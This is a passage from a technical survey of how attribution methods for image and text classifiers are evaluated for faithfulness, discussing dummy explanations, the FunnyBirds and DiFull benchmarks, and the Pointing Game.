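Another check is to score explanations that contain no information about the model. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared nine attribution methods with three such dummies: a random map, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre of every image. They used 2,000 photos from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they also tested how well each faithfulness score's rankings agreed across four fills: black, white and two kinds of random value.

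Two of the scores, pixel flipping and Selectivity, were versions of the deletion test. Pixel flipping replaces individual pixels, while Selectivity replaces patches (14 by 14 pixels on ImageNet). For Selectivity, the rank correlation between any two fills was above 0.85, so fewer than 5 of the 66 pairs of methods changed order. For pixel flipping, some correlations were below 0.2, so more than 26 pairs changed order between those fills.

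Selectivity looks much more trustworthy by this standard, but both scores ranked the random map well on a ResNet50. No faithfulness score that Stassin and colleagues tested consistently ranked all three dummies badly across the networks and datasets.

The random map is the clearest of the three checks. Objects in ImageNet photos are often near the centre, so a central spot may cover many of the pixels the network uses, and an edge detector may find useful pixels by accident. A good score for either shows that an explanation can do well without using the model, but the test may still have correctly measured the effect of removing those pixels.

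### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided choosing a fill in *FunnyBirds* by rendering their own images. They created 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, they rendered the scene again without it, so the new image showed whatever was behind the beak.

The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so such birds are within the network's training distribution. If several species match the remaining parts, the training label divides the probability equally between them. For example, if two species differ only in their beaks, a bird without a beak is labelled 50% for each.

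Hesse and colleagues designed the species, so they know which sets of parts are enough to identify each one. A network that classifies the birds almost perfectly must use at least one of these sets. One check compares the explanation with the set it matches best. This allows for redundant evidence, but an explanation that highlights the beak and tail can pass even if the network relied on the wings and feet.

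Another check works like the single-deletion score for ImageNet photos, with bird parts in place of patches. It rescales the rank correlation r between the drops in output and the attributions:

score = 0.5 + r/2.

A random attribution scores 0.5 on average, and one that swaps two neighbouring parts in an otherwise correct ranking scores 0.95. Hesse and colleagues treat the drops only as estimates of the true importances, because the calculation assumes that the network processes each part separately.

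In a test of 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, BagNet had the best overall score, and integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. All the methods had trouble ranking the parts by importance. The order of RISE and gradient times input also changed between networks even though the removal method stayed the same, so not every reversal is due to the fill.

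FunnyBirds shows how a tester can avoid ordinary fills, but it does not rank them. A useful next experiment would replace the same parts with grey, blur and inpainting, and compare which fill gives results closest to those from re-rendering.

### Photo grids with disconnected cells

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, modified networks so that parts of an image cannot affect the output. In their DiFull test, they arrange four photos in a grid, process each one separately and give each its own classification head, the part of the network that produces the class scores. The score for the top-left photo then cannot depend on the other three, so any credit an attribution gives them is wrong. The test itself replaces no pixels, so it needs no fill.

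The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct photo. A perfect attribution gets 1, and one that spreads its credit evenly gets 0.25. Rao and colleagues put photos of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells to catch methods that highlight every object of a class, such as every dog, whether or not the network used it.

On two networks trained on ImageNet, gradient-based methods were almost perfect and occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM, applied at the last convolutional layer as it normally is, highlighted both photos of the repeated class. It averages the gradient over the whole grid, so it cannot distinguish the photo that affected the score from the other one.

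RISE did badly, even though it had scored best in the 2018 deletion test with a zero fill. Rao and colleagues point out that RISE's random masks can give a disconnected pixel credit because it was visible together with an important one. The constant in the linear formula for RISE may also contribute, because DiFull counts it as credit for the disconnected photos, while a deletion test ignores it.

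A good DiFull result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a method can pass while ranking the pixels within the correct photo badly. Saliency, for example, passes because the gradient for a disconnected photo is zero by construction. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull does not test attributions within the correct photo, because the right answer there is unknown.

Tests that compare attributions with object outlines also need no fill, but they can give a low score to an attribution known to be correct. Wang and Wang (2022) changed one weight for each class in a linear digit classifier so that the top-left pixel contributed most to every class score. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the correct attribution's score on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-ranked pixel is inside a box around the digit, fell from 100% to 0%. The pixel raises every class score equally,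 which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so even for this linear model the correct attribution depends on whether it is meant to explain the scores or the probabilities.

### From synthetic scenes to photographs and text

Hesse and colleagues say that FunnyBirds is not fully representative of natural images and recommend using it alongside tests on photos, but they also conclude that their findings seem to carry over well to real data. Their later single-deletion test on ImageNet photos gives this some support, because BagNet came first in both tests. The evidence for other methods is less clear. Integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on average on FunnyBirds, but on a fine-tuned ResNet50 it did so only with a noise baseline, not with zeros.

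One obstacle is that the bird networks learned to handle missing parts, but most photo classifiers did not. Photos also rarely divide into a few parts that a tester can remove cleanly. A network may classify a dog by the texture of its coat, which covers much of the body, or by the surrounding snow.

Some failures in DiFull also occur in ordinary networks, but others may not. RISE adds a constant to every pixel in both, but Grad-CAM's error depends on DiFull's separate classification heads. In an ordinary network, two dogs in the same photo can both raise the score for "dog", so highlighting both may be correct.

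The results are even less informative about text, where there is no equivalent of rendering the same scene without one object. *Double Trouble* (2021), which studies text classifiers, notes that there are no correct explanations to compare with and uses six measures instead. One measure deletes words, and another replaces each one with BERT's top suggestion.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that its own attribution method did slightly worse than others on an insertion test with the language models Llama and Mistral. The paper attributes this to the method's dense heatmaps, in which small amounts of noise can change how the words are ranked. That is plausible, but the method may also be less faithful, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

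A text version of DiFull could join several passages and give each its own classification head. Any credit for one head's output that went to words in the other passages would then be wrong. This test would catch some bad attributions, but it would not show whether a tester should delete a word, mask it or replace it with another.
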